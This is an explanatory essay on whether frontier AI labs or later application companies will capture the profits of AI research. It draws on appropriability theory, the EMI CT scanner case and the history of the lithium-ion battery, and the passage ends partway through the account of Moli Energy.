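# Who profits from frontier AI research: the battery comparison and the case that later application companies will gain more than the labs

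## The claim and its premises

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google. They spend billions of dollars a year on research, and their investors expect a large profit in return. According to *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026), investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May.

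Economists, investors and commentators disagree about whether the labs will ever earn profits on that scale. Some expect AI to be worth an enormous amount to the world but most of the money to go to others. In one version of this view, companies that later build products on the labs' results will gain the most. One argument for this compares AI with batteries, an industry in which several of the organisations behind the key advances sold up, went bankrupt or left the business.

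### The layers of the industry

Economists often describe the AI industry as a stack of layers, each selling to the one above it. Gambacorta and Shreeti, in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, count five: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models and applications. Profits are easier to follow with four groups: chips and data centres, models, applications, and users.

Chips and data centres are the bottom layer. Nvidia designs AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML builds machines TSMC needs for this. Amazon, Microsoft and Google fill data centres with such chips and rent out the computing power, which is called cloud computing. Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) describes both the chip and cloud businesses as dominated by a few firms.

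A model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers, and the developer pays for it before the model earns anything. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and each request costs money. Most labs keep their weights secret and charge for access by the token, a word or piece of a word. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run and adapt it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

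Applications are products for a particular use. The coding tool Cursor, for example, combined models from several developers with its own instructions and software. Labs also sell applications, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs on its own models. Economists call it vertical integration when one firm does several stages of production itself. The users, from law firms to students, are the last group.

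Suppose a law firm uses an AI product to review a contract, which saves it $100 of work. The firm pays the application company $20. The application company pays a lab $6 for tokens, and the lab pays a cloud company $3 for computing. Of the $100, the law firm keeps $80, the application company $14, the lab $3, and the cloud company and its suppliers $3. The $100 is value creation, the total benefit of the technology. Value capture is the part of it that a given firm keeps as profit after paying its other bills.

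The lab's revenue here is $6, everything its customer pays. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving the customer, is 50%. The remaining $3 must cover research, training and salaries, and anything left is operating profit. A lab that handled a billion such reviews in a year would have $6 billion in revenue and $3 billion after serving costs. If it spent $5 billion on research and training, it would report an operating loss of $2 billion, even though each review brought in more than it cost to serve.

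### The argument, step by step

The case that application companies will gain more than the labs has six premises:

1. Frontier research is very expensive.
2. Its results soon reach firms that did not pay for it.
3. Competition among firms with similar models then keeps the price of using a model near the cost of running it.
4. The scarce things that earn a lasting profit lie in applications: customers, private data, knowledge of a trade, a place in people's daily work.
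5. The labs cannot secure those things for themselves.
6. The history of batteries shows the same pattern.

Hardly anyone disputes that frontier AI research is expensive. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's *Three theses on AI value capture* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of frontier training runs has grown roughly 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a lab that spends $1 billion on one training run spends nearly $14 billion on its successor three years later. 凤凰网's *AI红利究竟被谁吃了？* ("Who actually ate the AI dividend?", 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus. In the first half of the year, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure alone. It has also promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $269 billion under contracts that run into the 2030s, and in principle it owes the minimum even if it leaves the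 machines idle.

A business with high costs can still be profitable. Drug companies spend heavily on research but can earn the money back, because patents stop others from copying a successful drug for years. Economists use the term appropriability for the degree to which whoever pays for an innovation can keep others from profiting from it. A spillover is the benefit that goes to people who did not pay. Premise 2 is, in effect, that AI research has low appropriability and large spillovers. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that a frontier model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears, and that open-source and Chinese competitors a few months behind give away the kind of model that the labs sell.

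The prediction of low prices rests on the Bertrand paradox, a standard result in economics. If two firms sell the same thing, each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, so they keep undercutting each other until the price reaches the cost of producing one more unit. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur (2026) argue that inference fits these conditions unusually well, since the leading models perform alike, the labs have similar costs and customers can switch easily.

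"Cost" in premise 3 means only the cost of inference. In the law-firm case, the price of the tokens would fall from $6 towards $3, leaving the lab nothing to repay the cost of training. Narayanan and Kapur calculate what thin margins would mean for the whole industry. Forecasters expect $4–8 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To earn that back in five years at a net margin of 5%, AI companies would need revenue of $16–32 trillion a year, the upper end of which is a quarter of today's world economy.

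The forum post *AGI companies won't profit from AGI* takes the reasoning further, predicting that once AI systems do the research that improves them, labs with similar chips and data will arrive at nearly identical models and margins will fall to zero. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The prediction assumes that no lab gets far enough ahead to have a monopoly. Some people at OpenAI expect their company to get such a lead. Smith (2026), in *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?*, describes raising worries about costs and competition with current and former staff, who replied that these didn't matter because OpenAI would reach AGI first.

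Premise 4 draws on an idea that the economist David Teece published in 1986. To earn money, an invention needs what Teece called complementary assets, such as factories, distribution, a brand or customer relationships. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) explains that when the invention is easy to imitate, whoever controls these assets tends to get the profit. Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of a tax authority that wants AI to flag suspected fraud. Existing models can cross-check the files, but every decision against a taxpayer needs a legal justification and may face an appeal, and a better model helps little with either.

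The example supports a somewhat different conclusion from the one the argument needs. The scarce thing is the ability to reorganise the authority's work, which the authority itself holds as the user. A software company that sells to the authority may get some of the benefit or almost none. Showing that the profit lies above the model therefore doesn't show that it goes to application companies, though writers on this subject often infer one from the other.

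The argument depends most on premise 5. If the labs can build the applications themselves, low model prices merely give them a reason to enter that business. Narayanan and Kapur accept nearly all of the earlier premises but conclude that the labs will probably escape the trap by moving into products, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT, which has long brought in most of its revenue. Some evidence points the other way. Peterson discusses Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, which chose to develop its own AI because it needed models shaped around its machines and OpenAI's remit was too broad for that. Figure's choice shows that an application company can sometimes keep the crucial skill in-house, but it is weaker evidence about legal work or programming, where a general model is already close to what the customer wants.

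The battery comparison is an argument by analogy with no particular author. The other five premises would support the conclusion without it, but it adds evidence that such a chain of events does happen. The Information, writing only about batteries, reported that Americans or US institutions invented the batteries in virtually every electric car and personal device, while manufacturers in Asia captured nearly all of the gain. The comparison applies to AI only if the two industries are alike in the ways that determine who earns money.

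### Three ways to read "who profits"

People who say that capital will "accrue to" application companies may mean any of three things. The first is share of current profit, or how much of the industry's profit this year goes to each group of firms. The second is return on capital, which compares a firm's profit over time with all the money investors put into it. The third is survival as an independent firm. A firm can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, as these invented labs show.

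| Invented lab | What happens | Profit in a typical year | What investors get back | Still independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Raises $2 billion; a larger firm buys it after five years for $8 billion | None, it loses money every year | $8 billion on $2 billion | No |
| Birch | Raises $40 billion; pays its owners $1 billion a year for 20 years, after which their shares are worth $10 billion | $1 billion | $30 billion on $40 billion | Yes |
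| Cedar | Raises $2 billion and goes bankrupt; a rival buys the remains for $300 million, which goes to creditors | None | Nothing | No |

Alder was acquired without ever having a profitable year, but its investors quadrupled their money, a return of about 32% a year. Birch outlived Alder and looked far healthier in any given year, yet its investors got back less than they put in. On paper, Cedar ended the same way as Alder, since it was also acquired.

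A history that describes innovators only as "acquired", "dissolved" or "unprofitable" doesn't show whether their investors made money. "Acquired" means the owner changed, but investors' returns depend on the price and on how much they had put in. "Dissolved" means the company no longer exists as a legal entity, which can follow a lucrative merger or a collapse. After a collapse, creditors are paid first and shareholders usually get little. "Unprofitable" means costs exceeded revenues over some period, and a company can lose money for years and then sell for a high price.

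Acquisitions differ so much that an investor would learn almost nothing from a list that only marked companies "acquired". Malcom McLean founded SeaLand, the company that pioneered container shipping, and sold it to the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds in 1969. According to Neumann's Colossus essay *AI Will Not Make You Rich* (2025), an early investor, Daniel Ludwig, bought SeaLand shares at $8.50 in 1965 and sold them at $50 four years later, while R.J. Reynolds was disappointed with its purchase. The American battery maker A123 opened a factory before it had the sales to fill it and went bankrupt, according to BNN Bloomberg's *What America learned from the demise of its EV battery pioneer*, and the Chinese car-parts maker Wanxiang bought what was left in 2013.

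Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that a lab can ever stop spending, because a lab that skips the next training run loses its lead. They do not deny that a lab can report a profit, but it could report a respectable one now and then while returning very little on the total invested. Investors' returns also depend on when they bought. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and at more than five times that in May 2026, so the same outcome could reward the earlier buyers and disappoint the later ones.

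### If the labs lose, who wins?

The labs could still win by staying ahead or by moving into products. One lab could also fail while another prospers. Smith's examples are Yahoo, BlackBerry and Nokia, early leaders that lost out while their industries thrived.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect part of the profit to go to Nvidia, TSMC and the makers of memory chips, because they see the labs as squeezed between suppliers with great market power and customers who can leave at will. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the value does not lie in models at all and predicts that cloud companies will prove far more durable than model companies.

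Large software firms that existed long before ChatGPT have an advantage because they already have customers. A Semafor column of August 2025, which predicted that models would become as interchangeable as electricity, named Salesforce, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, as likely winners. Microsoft can add its AI assistant to an office package that companies already pay for, which makes it hard for anyone else to sell an assistant separately. These firms sell applications, so their success would fit a loose version of the claim, but it would not help investors in new companies. Axios' *AI race's winner might not yet be born* (2025) is more encouraging for those investors. It notes that Google, which eventually won the competition over web browsers, did not exist when Netscape and Microsoft were fighting it in the mid-1990s.

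Users may gain the most, through low prices. Neumann expects model builders and application companies to compete away their profits and customers to gain instead, much as cheap container shipping helped IKEA and Walmart more than it helped most shipping lines. These gains can be hard to find in company accounts, because a business whose rivals all adopt the same cheap tool may have to pass the savings on to its own customers. 凤凰网 cites an observation by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, that profit margins have risen at the seven largest American technology companies but have not improved similarly at the other 493 firms in the S&P 500.

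Lower profits for the labs therefore don't guarantee higher profits for application companies. Suppose competition pushes the price of the law firm's tokens from $6 to $3. If the application company can still charge $20, it keeps $17 instead of $14. But if ten companies sell contract reviewers that are about equally good, they will undercut one another as the labs did. The price might drop to $5, leaving the application company $2 and the law firm $95. To keep the money, the application company needs something that its rivals cannot easily copy. A crash among the labs might not help it either. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could use a crash to absorb their weakened rivals.

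## Why the firm that pays for research may not profit from it

The idea that research mostly enriches other people is much older than AI. According to the Cato Institute (2020), Francis Bacon argued in 1605 that no individual could capture all the benefits of pure science. Economists developed the idea into a theory around 1960, and David Teece added complementary assets to it in 1986.

### Knowledge is expensive to make and cheap to reuse

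Richard Nelson's 1959 article *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* is about research that aims at understanding rather than a particular product. Such research earns money only through the later inventions it makes possible, and nobody can predict what those will be or which firms will be able to make them. At the chemical company DuPont, for example, chemists studying large molecules noticed that they could draw a thread out of one molten material by dipping a rod in it, and the project led to nylon. DuPont could use nylon widely because it already had businesses in textiles, cars and military supplies. A firm with one narrow product would have had much less use for it. Companies that work in many industries should therefore be more willing to pay for basic research, and French company data for 2000–2006 fit this, even after allowing for firm size.

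*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) treats an invention as a piece of information. Information may cost a great deal to produce, but passing it on costs almost nothing. Once the owner has sold it to one customer, that customer can reproduce it and sell it too. It is also hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they have no reason to pay. The owner can keep it secret and use it alone, but any productive use reveals some of it, and employees take it with them to their next job.

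Patents solve only part of the problem. If a laboratory runs elaborate tests and finds that a certain metal withstands heat, a patent might let it charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance. But the tests also tell other inventors that chemically similar metals are worth trying, and whatever they find owes something to the original work. Arrow thought a law that made all these inventors pay would have to be "unimaginably complex and subtle". He concluded that private firms would spend less on research than is best for society, and that the shortfall would be greatest in basic research, whose results are useful mainly for doing more research.

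Copying can discourage research. Suppose a firm spends 100 on developing a new product. If it is the only seller, it earns 150 after production costs, a gain of 50. If a rival copies the product, competition lowers the price and each firm earns only 30 after production costs, so the innovator loses 70. The rival will enter only if copying costs it less than 30. If copying costs 20, the rival gains 10 from research that the innovator paid for. Customers also gain, because most of the profit lost to competition reaches them as lower prices.

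The innovator can foresee this. If it puts the chance of being copied at *p*, it expects to gain 50 − 120*p*, which is negative once *p* exceeds about 42%. A firm that thinks copying is more likely than that will not do the research, and then nobody gets the product. The chance of being copied depends largely on what copying costs, which varies a lot between industries.

Competition among the firms that use an invention harms the inventor far less than competition from people who copy it. Arrow proved this for an inventor who can charge royalties. Suppose many firms make a product for 10 a unit, and competition keeps the price at 10, at which they sell 100 units. Someone invents a way to make it for 8 and charges the firms a royalty of 2 a unit. The firms still sell at 10 and make no profit, while the inventor collects 200, the entire benefit of her invention.

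An inventor tends to capture a smaller share of the benefit from a bigger breakthrough, even if nobody can copy her. If her method cuts the cost per unit to 2, she could charge a royalty of 8, leave the price at 10 and collect 800 on 100 units. But if customers would buy 150 units at a price of 8, she would choose a royalty of 6 and collect 900. The lower price gives customers a benefit worth about 250 that she cannot collect. By the same reasoning, competition from other labs with equally good models would hurt an AI lab, but fierce competition among application companies would not, as long as the lab could still charge them a fee.

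In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) still held that basic findings should be open to everyone, but admitted that in 1959 he had wrongly assumed that nobody could patent them. Firms had since patented isolated genes and purified proteins. He had also believed that basic researchers give little thought to practical uses, but changed his mind after studying the transistor. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories had built an amplifier that worked, though not in the way they predicted, and trying to explain it led Shockley to new physics. Nelson counted computer science among the fields where the search for understanding and the search for useful products go together. In such fields, a company's basic research may yield a product sooner than the 1959 theory implies.

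### What an inventor needs besides the invention

Arrow's theory explains how others get hold of an invention, but explains little about which of them will make money from it. Teece begins *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his 1986 article, with a list of innovators that lost out. Royal Crown was the first company to sell cola in cans and the first to sell diet cola, but Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost immediately. Bowmar introduced the pocket calculator and went out of business. De Havilland's Comet jet airliner entered service several years before Boeing's 707, but the company gained little from its lead.

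Some of these losses occur because the invention is easy to copy. Anyone who reads about the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for planning problems, can use it, whereas Coca-Cola has kept its syrup formula secret. Some licensors of petrochemical processes are especially well protected because the process needs a catalyst that customers cannot learn to make by analysing a sample. A customer who breaks the contract therefore risks losing its supply of the catalyst and having to close the plant.

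Who profits also depends on timing. In a young industry, firms sell products of very different designs, as when steam cars competed with petrol cars. Eventually customers settle on one design, such as the Ford Model T, and firms then compete mainly on price, which favours those with large factories and low costs. Where copying is easy, a follower can improve on the pioneer's design before customers have settled, and its version may become the standard. Teece thought this danger was greatest where each attempt is very expensive. De Havilland, for example, had already put a flawed aircraft into production and could not switch to the kind of design that became standard.

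The complementary assets come in three kinds, depending on how the innovation and the asset rely on each other. Generic assets have many uses. For example, a factory can make a new running shoe with ordinary equipment, apart from the moulds. With specialised assets, the dependence runs one way. Container shipping needed trucks to carry the containers inland, but truck owners needed containers much less because they could cheaply go back to ordinary flatbeds. With cospecialised assets, the innovation and the asset depend on each other. When Mazda sold cars with a rotary engine, the cars needed special repair shops, and the shops needed Mazda's cars.

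An innovator can hire generic assets from any of several suppliers, but the owner of a specialised asset can ask for much more. If copying is easy and one firm controls the only such asset, that firm could conceivably take all the profit. In the invented example, suppose that nobody copies the product but a distributor controls access to the customers and takes half of the 150. The innovator keeps 75, which is 25 less than it spent. It would lose money if the distributor took any share above a third.

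An innovator can lose out through copying, through missing complementary assets, or through both, in which case it would get back 15 of its 100. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel, in *Appropriability Strategies to Capture Value from Innovation*, treat these as the two main influences on an innovator's profit and stress how they interact. A stronger patent would not make the distributor accept a smaller share today, but it might give the innovator time to build its own distribution.

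Teece advised innovators to own a critical specialised asset if their technology is easy to imitate and they can afford the asset. Relying on a partner is cheaper, but the partner may learn the technology and become a competitor. His example of success was IBM's 1981 personal computer, an ordinary machine that sold because IBM had a trusted name and access to shops, and because outside firms wrote software for it. Teece acknowledged that makers of compatible computers were cutting into IBM's position, but thought that IBM's return on the investment must have been attractive.

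Over the next two decades, much of the personal computer industry's profit went to Microsoft and Intel, which supplied the operating system and the processor. IBM sold its PC business to the Chinese company Lenovo in 2005. This outcome fits Teece's theory better than his own reading of the case did, because every manufacturer of compatible machines needed those two components. It also points to a weakness in the theory, which is that the critical asset is much easier to identify after seeing who profited. In the mid-1980s, IBM's brand and distribution looked like the scarce assets.

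### EMI and the CT scanner

Teece's fullest example is EMI, a British company that was best known for records but also had an electronics business. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield invented the first commercial CT scanner, which takes X-ray measurements from many angles and computes a picture of a slice through the body. Organs and bones don't overlap in this picture as they do in an ordinary X-ray.

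The CT scanner was cheap to invent. Hounsfield had the idea in 1967, and the director of his laboratory refused to fund it without outside money. According to *How CT happened* (Schulz, Stein and Pelc, 2021), the British health department gave £2,500 the next year and EMI added about as much. Total funding had reached £69,000 by 1 October 1971, when a London hospital made the first scan of a living patient. The widespread belief that EMI's profits from the Beatles paid for the work is an urban legend, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *40 years of CT*.

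Most radiologists had told Hounsfield they saw little use for the machine, and an early estimate put the world market at 12 units. After they saw pictures of patients' brains, EMI took several orders at a Chicago trade show in December 1972, each with a non-refundable $100,000 deposit. Mitchell (1991) reports in the business-school case study *Playing leap-frog with Elephants* that by the end of 1977 EMI had sold more than 300 scanners at $300,000 to $600,000 each. In 1976 medical electronics brought in almost a fifth of EMI's pre-tax income.

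By then EMI had many competitors. It had applied for patents in several countries, but most rivals ignored them and hoped that a court would strike them down or that EMI would settle. A competitor could also buy a scanner and take it apart. EMI's first model moved a single beam across the head in small steps and took five minutes per scan. Within about four years, rivals had introduced three further generations of design. General Electric's machine, which swung a fan-shaped beam around the patient, took about five seconds. EMI's still took 18 seconds, according to JIRA's *Development of the EMI 7070 and Beyond*.

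Much of the knowledge that helped the rivals came from universities and publicly funded research. The California companies Syntex and Varian built scanners under licence from Stanford University. The US National Cancer Institute funded the development of the fourth-generation design, which nobody patented and two larger manufacturers soon adopted.

EMI also lacked the organisation to sell and maintain such complicated machines. Hospitals needed training, and a broken scanner cost them money every day. At the end of 1974 EMI had five people for sales and service in the United States, and it soon had a backlog of more than a year's orders. General Electric had the largest radiology sales network in the country, and some hospitals bought nearly all their X-ray equipment from it. Buyers also became warier of newcomers after several small scanner companies quit and left hospitals with machines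 that nobody could repair.

In continental Europe and Japan, EMI relied on X-ray companies to sell its scanners. It also licensed its Japanese distributor, Toshiba, to make them, and by early 1978 Toshiba was developing its own scanner from the licensed design. Teece saw this as a danger of partnerships.

EMI lost its lead in the American market in 1976, won it back in 1977 and lost it again in 1978 to Technicare, a maker of nuclear-medicine equipment. General Electric overtook Technicare soon afterwards. Around the same time, American regulators began to require approval for expensive hospital equipment, which reduced sales. In October 1979 Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize with Allan Cormack, a physicist who had worked out the mathematics independently in the 1960s. Thorn Electrical Industries rescued EMI that year and then sold the scanner business to General Electric. EMI continued to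 receive royalties, but other companies made most of the profit from CT.

### Why EMI lost

Teece blames EMI's lack of a training and service organisation and the weak legal protection for its invention. He thought EMI could probably have solved the problem by partnering with a company such as Siemens. Garicano and Saa-Requejo use the same case as a warning to AI labs but explain it differently. They say EMI spent all the revenue from its invention on staying ahead and so needed a rescue. If they are right, a partner with a good sales force would not have saved it.

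EMI's figures do not support the claim that it reinvested everything. More than 300 scanners at $300,000 or more each would have brought in at least $90 million before discounts by the end of 1977. By then, EMI's annual spending on medical research had risen from almost nothing to about $10 million, and the division was contributing to company profits in 1976. But the figures end just before the slump, and the research burden was growing. EMI's British engineers wanted to improve the cheaper second-generation machine, while its American engineers wanted to match General Electric's speed. In 1978 EMI bought a third-generation design while already working on a fourth-generation one.

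What happened to the other newcomers fits Teece's explanation better. Varian and Syntex had more advanced designs than EMI's original scanner, and both soon left the market. American Science & Engineering, which built the first fourth-generation scanner, sold few and passed the design to the drug company Pfizer. General Electric and Siemens, which stayed, had long-standing customers in radiology departments, but they also had good machines and plenty of money, so the case cannot separate the effect of a sales network from that of technical progress.

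EMI's management made things worse. Prospect's *Scanner in the works* describes a board that bought the Blackpool Tower and a restaurant chain while the medical business had no full-time head for some time. Better managers might have found a partner or chosen one design earlier.

One EMI scanner sold for more than the £69,000 it took to invent the product, so EMI is a weaker example of an innovator that could not recover its research costs. But EMI failed to keep a profitable business once others could make scanners. A frontier lab would be in a worse position if the same thing happened to it, because it spends billions before it has anything to sell.

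### Why firms pay for basic research anyway

It is odd that any company pays for basic research if rivals can use the results for free. The economist Nathan Rosenberg addressed this in a 1990 article, *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* One of his answers is that being first can be valuable even if others follow. A company may also make a basic discovery by accident while working on a practical problem. For example, two physicists at Bell Laboratories found radiation left over from the Big Bang while looking for the source of noise in an antenna.

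Rosenberg's most influential answer concerns other people's research. A company without active scientists may not notice an important result elsewhere, or may not understand what to do with it. He called basic research a ticket of admission to an information network. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal made this idea into a model in 1989 and developed it further in 1990. They called a firm's ability to recognise and use outside knowledge its absorptive capacity. In their model, a firm's stock of useful knowledge *z* is

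*z* = *M* + *γ*(*θS* + *T*)

where *M* is the firm's own research, *S* is the research of its rivals, *θ* is the share of that research that leaks out, and *T* is knowledge from universities and other outside sources. The factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of all this outside knowledge that the firm can absorb, and it rises with the firm's own research.

Suppose that rivals do 200 units of research, half of it leaks out, and universities add another 100, so that 200 units of knowledge are available from outside the firm. A firm that does no research has a *γ* of zero and gets none of it. If 50 units of its own research raise *γ* to 0.4, the firm ends up with 130 units of knowledge, 80 of which come from others' research. Spillovers reduce what a firm can keep for itself, but they also give it more reason to do research, because it can learn more from rivals. In some industries, research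 spending could rise as a result.

Under this argument, copying is also more expensive than it looks. A firm without research staff must hire them before it can copy, and that cost counts towards the limit of 30 in the invented example. The scanner industry had firms with and without their own research staff. Pfizer bought its first design from outside, did well for about a year and could not compete when faster machines appeared. General Electric also licensed a design, but it had begun its own scanner research the year before and soon had a better machine.

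The firm that does the most research may still earn less than a competitor that does just enough to understand the leader's work. Large companies have cut back on basic research since the 1980s, while universities and venture-backed start-ups have become more important sources of new technology.

In 2018, Teece revised his theory in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* to cover technologies that many industries can use. The inventor of such a technology cannot own the complementary assets in every industry that adopts it. A digital product may also not work without other companies' products. For example, a new wireless technology is useless without phones, networks and software that support it. The inventor then usually has to license the technology, which is difficult when users can adopt it first and argue about payment later. If the technology is a platform, on which other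 firms build their own products, the inventor must also persuade those firms to invest while keeping some of the profit for itself.

Teece's revised theory predicts an unusually large gap between the value a general-purpose technology creates and the value its inventor captures. DuPont could use nylon in several of its own businesses, but no company has a business in every field where a general-purpose technology is useful. Peterson, who applies Teece's ideas to AI, notes that a lab whose model helps discover a successful drug might earn only the fee for using the model, unless it has negotiated royalties or a share of the business.

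## What happened to the organisations behind the lithium-ion battery

The battery comparison depends on the claim that the firms behind the main advances later failed or passed to other owners. Checking this claim means finding out who paid for the research behind each advance and what happened to them. No single company invented the lithium-ion battery. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Africa developed it from the early 1970s to around 2000.

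### How the cell works

A lithium-ion cell has two solid electrodes, the anode and the cathode, with a thin porous film called the separator between them. Lithium can slip in and out of gaps in each electrode's crystal structure, often between flat layers of atoms, with little damage. Chemists call this intercalation. In a charged cell, the lithium is in the anode. When the cell is in use, lithium ions (atoms that have given up an electron) travel to the cathode through a liquid called the electrolyte. The electrons cannot cross the liquid, so they flow through the device's circuits and power it. Charging drives the ions and electrons back to the anode.

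The energy in a cell is its voltage multiplied by the charge it can move, so a 4-volt cell holds two-thirds more energy than a 2.4-volt cell that moves the same charge. The electrodes set the voltage. Water starts to break down at about 1.5 volts, according to the chemist Akira Yoshino's Nobel lecture, *Brief History and Future of the Lithium-Ion Battery* (2019). A high-voltage cell therefore needs some other liquid, and the usual ones burn. Different organisations found the three parts that a practical battery required: a cathode that gave a high voltage, an anode that could hold lithium safely, and an electrolyte that did not destroy either of them.

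### Exxon's watch battery

The oil company Exxon paid for the first rechargeable battery of this kind. In the early 1970s it feared that oil production would peak within a few decades and was funding research into alternatives, according to Brian Potter's history of the battery, reposted by Bored Reading. In 1972 it hired M. Stanley Whittingham, a chemist at Stanford University who had been studying how ions moved through the solid electrolyte of an experimental Ford battery. Exxon put him to work on superconductors. While inserting potassium into one, tantalum disulfide, he noticed that the reaction released a lot of energy and thought of using it to store energy. Within a few months his team had built a battery with a titanium disulfide cathode, and they soon replaced the potassium, which was dangerous, with lithium.

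The cell gave about 2.4 volts, nearly twice the voltage of the nickel-cadmium batteries of the time. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2019* (2019) describes a test version that went through 1,100 partial charges without significant loss.

The battery's weak point was its lithium metal anode. Each time the battery recharged, lithium settled unevenly on the anode and formed needles, called dendrites, which could pierce the separator, short-circuit the cell and set the electrolyte on fire. Exxon mixed aluminium into the lithium to slow their growth, but then the cell wore out too quickly. By 1977 the company had a small button cell and a customer, the Swiss watch company Ebauches. By the early 1980s it had decided that the market was too small and a practical product too far away. It licensed the design to several companies, none of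 which succeeded, and closed its battery group.

Exxon's work on titanium disulfide batteries proved to other researchers that lithium could move in and out of a layered cathode hundreds of times. Nobody ever made much money from these batteries, so Exxon did not lose a profitable invention to its rivals.

### Oxford's cathode and Harwell's patent

John Goodenough, an American physicist who ran the inorganic chemistry laboratory at Oxford University, reasoned that an oxide would give a higher voltage than Whittingham's titanium disulfide. Koichi Mizushima, a visiting Japanese physicist, spent a year on the measurements. In 1980 the group reported that lithium cobalt oxide gave about 4 volts. Unlike the sulfide, the oxide contained lithium from the start, so the anode no longer had to supply it.

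Philip Wiseman, one of the four scientists who wrote the 1980 paper, recalls in Periodic Magazine, published by Oxford's chemistry department, that the European Economic Community sponsored the work and the US Air Force supported Mizushima. Oxford had no office for commercialising inventions. According to The Information's history, the university saw no obvious practical use for the cathode and refused to pay for a patent. Goodenough tried to sell the cathode to battery manufacturers, but they were not interested without a safe anode to go with it (Eisler, 2016, *Cold War computers, California supercars, and the pursuit of lithium-ion power*). The Atomic Energy Research Establishment at Harwell, a British government laboratory, agreed to take out the patent if Goodenough gave up his rights. Wiseman remembers Goodenough saying at the signing that nobody was going to get rich out of it.

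Harwell made good money from the patent once companies began to sell cells with cobalt oxide cathodes. Large Japanese manufacturers tried to overturn it. Sony based one attempt on a talk that Wiseman had given in Brussels in January 1979, since a public disclosure before the filing would have invalidated the patent, but Wiseman helped show that the meeting had been private. He received a consultancy fee, of which £450 remained after he spent £50 on a lithium-ion battery to see how Sony had solved the anode problem.

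Wiseman puts Harwell's royalties in the tens of millions, whereas Eisler puts them in the billions of dollars. Eisler's figure looks too high. The patents dated from around 1980 and expired around 2000, when the market was far smaller than the $20 billion that Yoshino expected for 2020. Even at a 5% royalty, manufacturers would have had to sell $40 billion of cells to owe Harwell $2 billion.

Goodenough aimed for voltage and paid less attention to safety, cost and durability, which left a great deal of work to whoever would make the battery. Eisler (2017), in *Materials research super batteries and the technopolitics of electric automobility*, argues that this was typical of materials researchers, who chose compounds for their reactivity and tended to treat a battery as a material rather than part of a larger machine.

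### Moli Energy

Moli Energy, near Vancouver, fits the claim about failed innovators much better than Exxon or Oxford. The physicist Rudi Haering, the University of British Columbia and the mining company Teck founded it in 1977 to turn Haering's research into a product. Its cell resembled Exxon's but had a molybdenum disulfide cathode. *New lessons from the epic story of Moli Energy* (Jarratt, 2020) reports that investors put in $120 million. By 1988 the company was spending $1 million a month and making 2.2-volt cells for mobile phones and laptops in Japan.

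On 10 August 1989 one of those phones caught fire and slightly burned its user. A recall of 10,000 phones followed. Moli first blamed damage during manufacturing. In its final findings months later, it blamed lithium metal itself, which could not cope with the way people ran their phones down over days and recharged them within hours. *History of the lithium-ion battery* counts four rechargeable batteries with lithium-metal anodes that reached the market and failed, including Exxon's and Moli's.

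With sales halted, Moli ran out of cash. In February 1990 the government of British Columbia called in a loan of about $20 million, secured by Moli's patents, and the company went into receivership. Within 48 hours the province announced that a group of Japanese companies would buy Moli for $5 million, about 4% of what investors had put in, although Moli still had assets of more than $58 million. Haering was convinced that the province had arranged the sale beforehand. The Japanese electronics company NEC later held about two-thirds of Moli and sold it to the Taiwanese firm E-One. Jarratt dates this sale to 1998, but *NEC Corp. Sells NEC Moli Energy to E-One Energy Technology* (Shepard, 2000) reported it as news in January 2000, which is better evidence. By 2020, under E-One, Moli was making about 10 million cells a month.

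Moli's backers lost their money because the product was unsafe, not because competitors copied it. But Moli also made a discovery that helped its competitors more than itself.

Graphite, a cheap form of carbon with flat layers, was an obvious replacement for lithium metal in the anode. But propylene carbonate, the usual solvent in the electrolyte, slipped between the layers along with the lithium and made the graphite flake apart. Ethylene carbonate, a close chemical relative, also reacts with graphite, but the reaction leaves a thin film on the surface that lets lithium ions through and keeps the solvent out. Battery researchers had mostly ignored ethylene carbonate because it is solid at room temperature. Mixing it with a thinner liquid solves that problem, and graphite has been the standard anode ever since.

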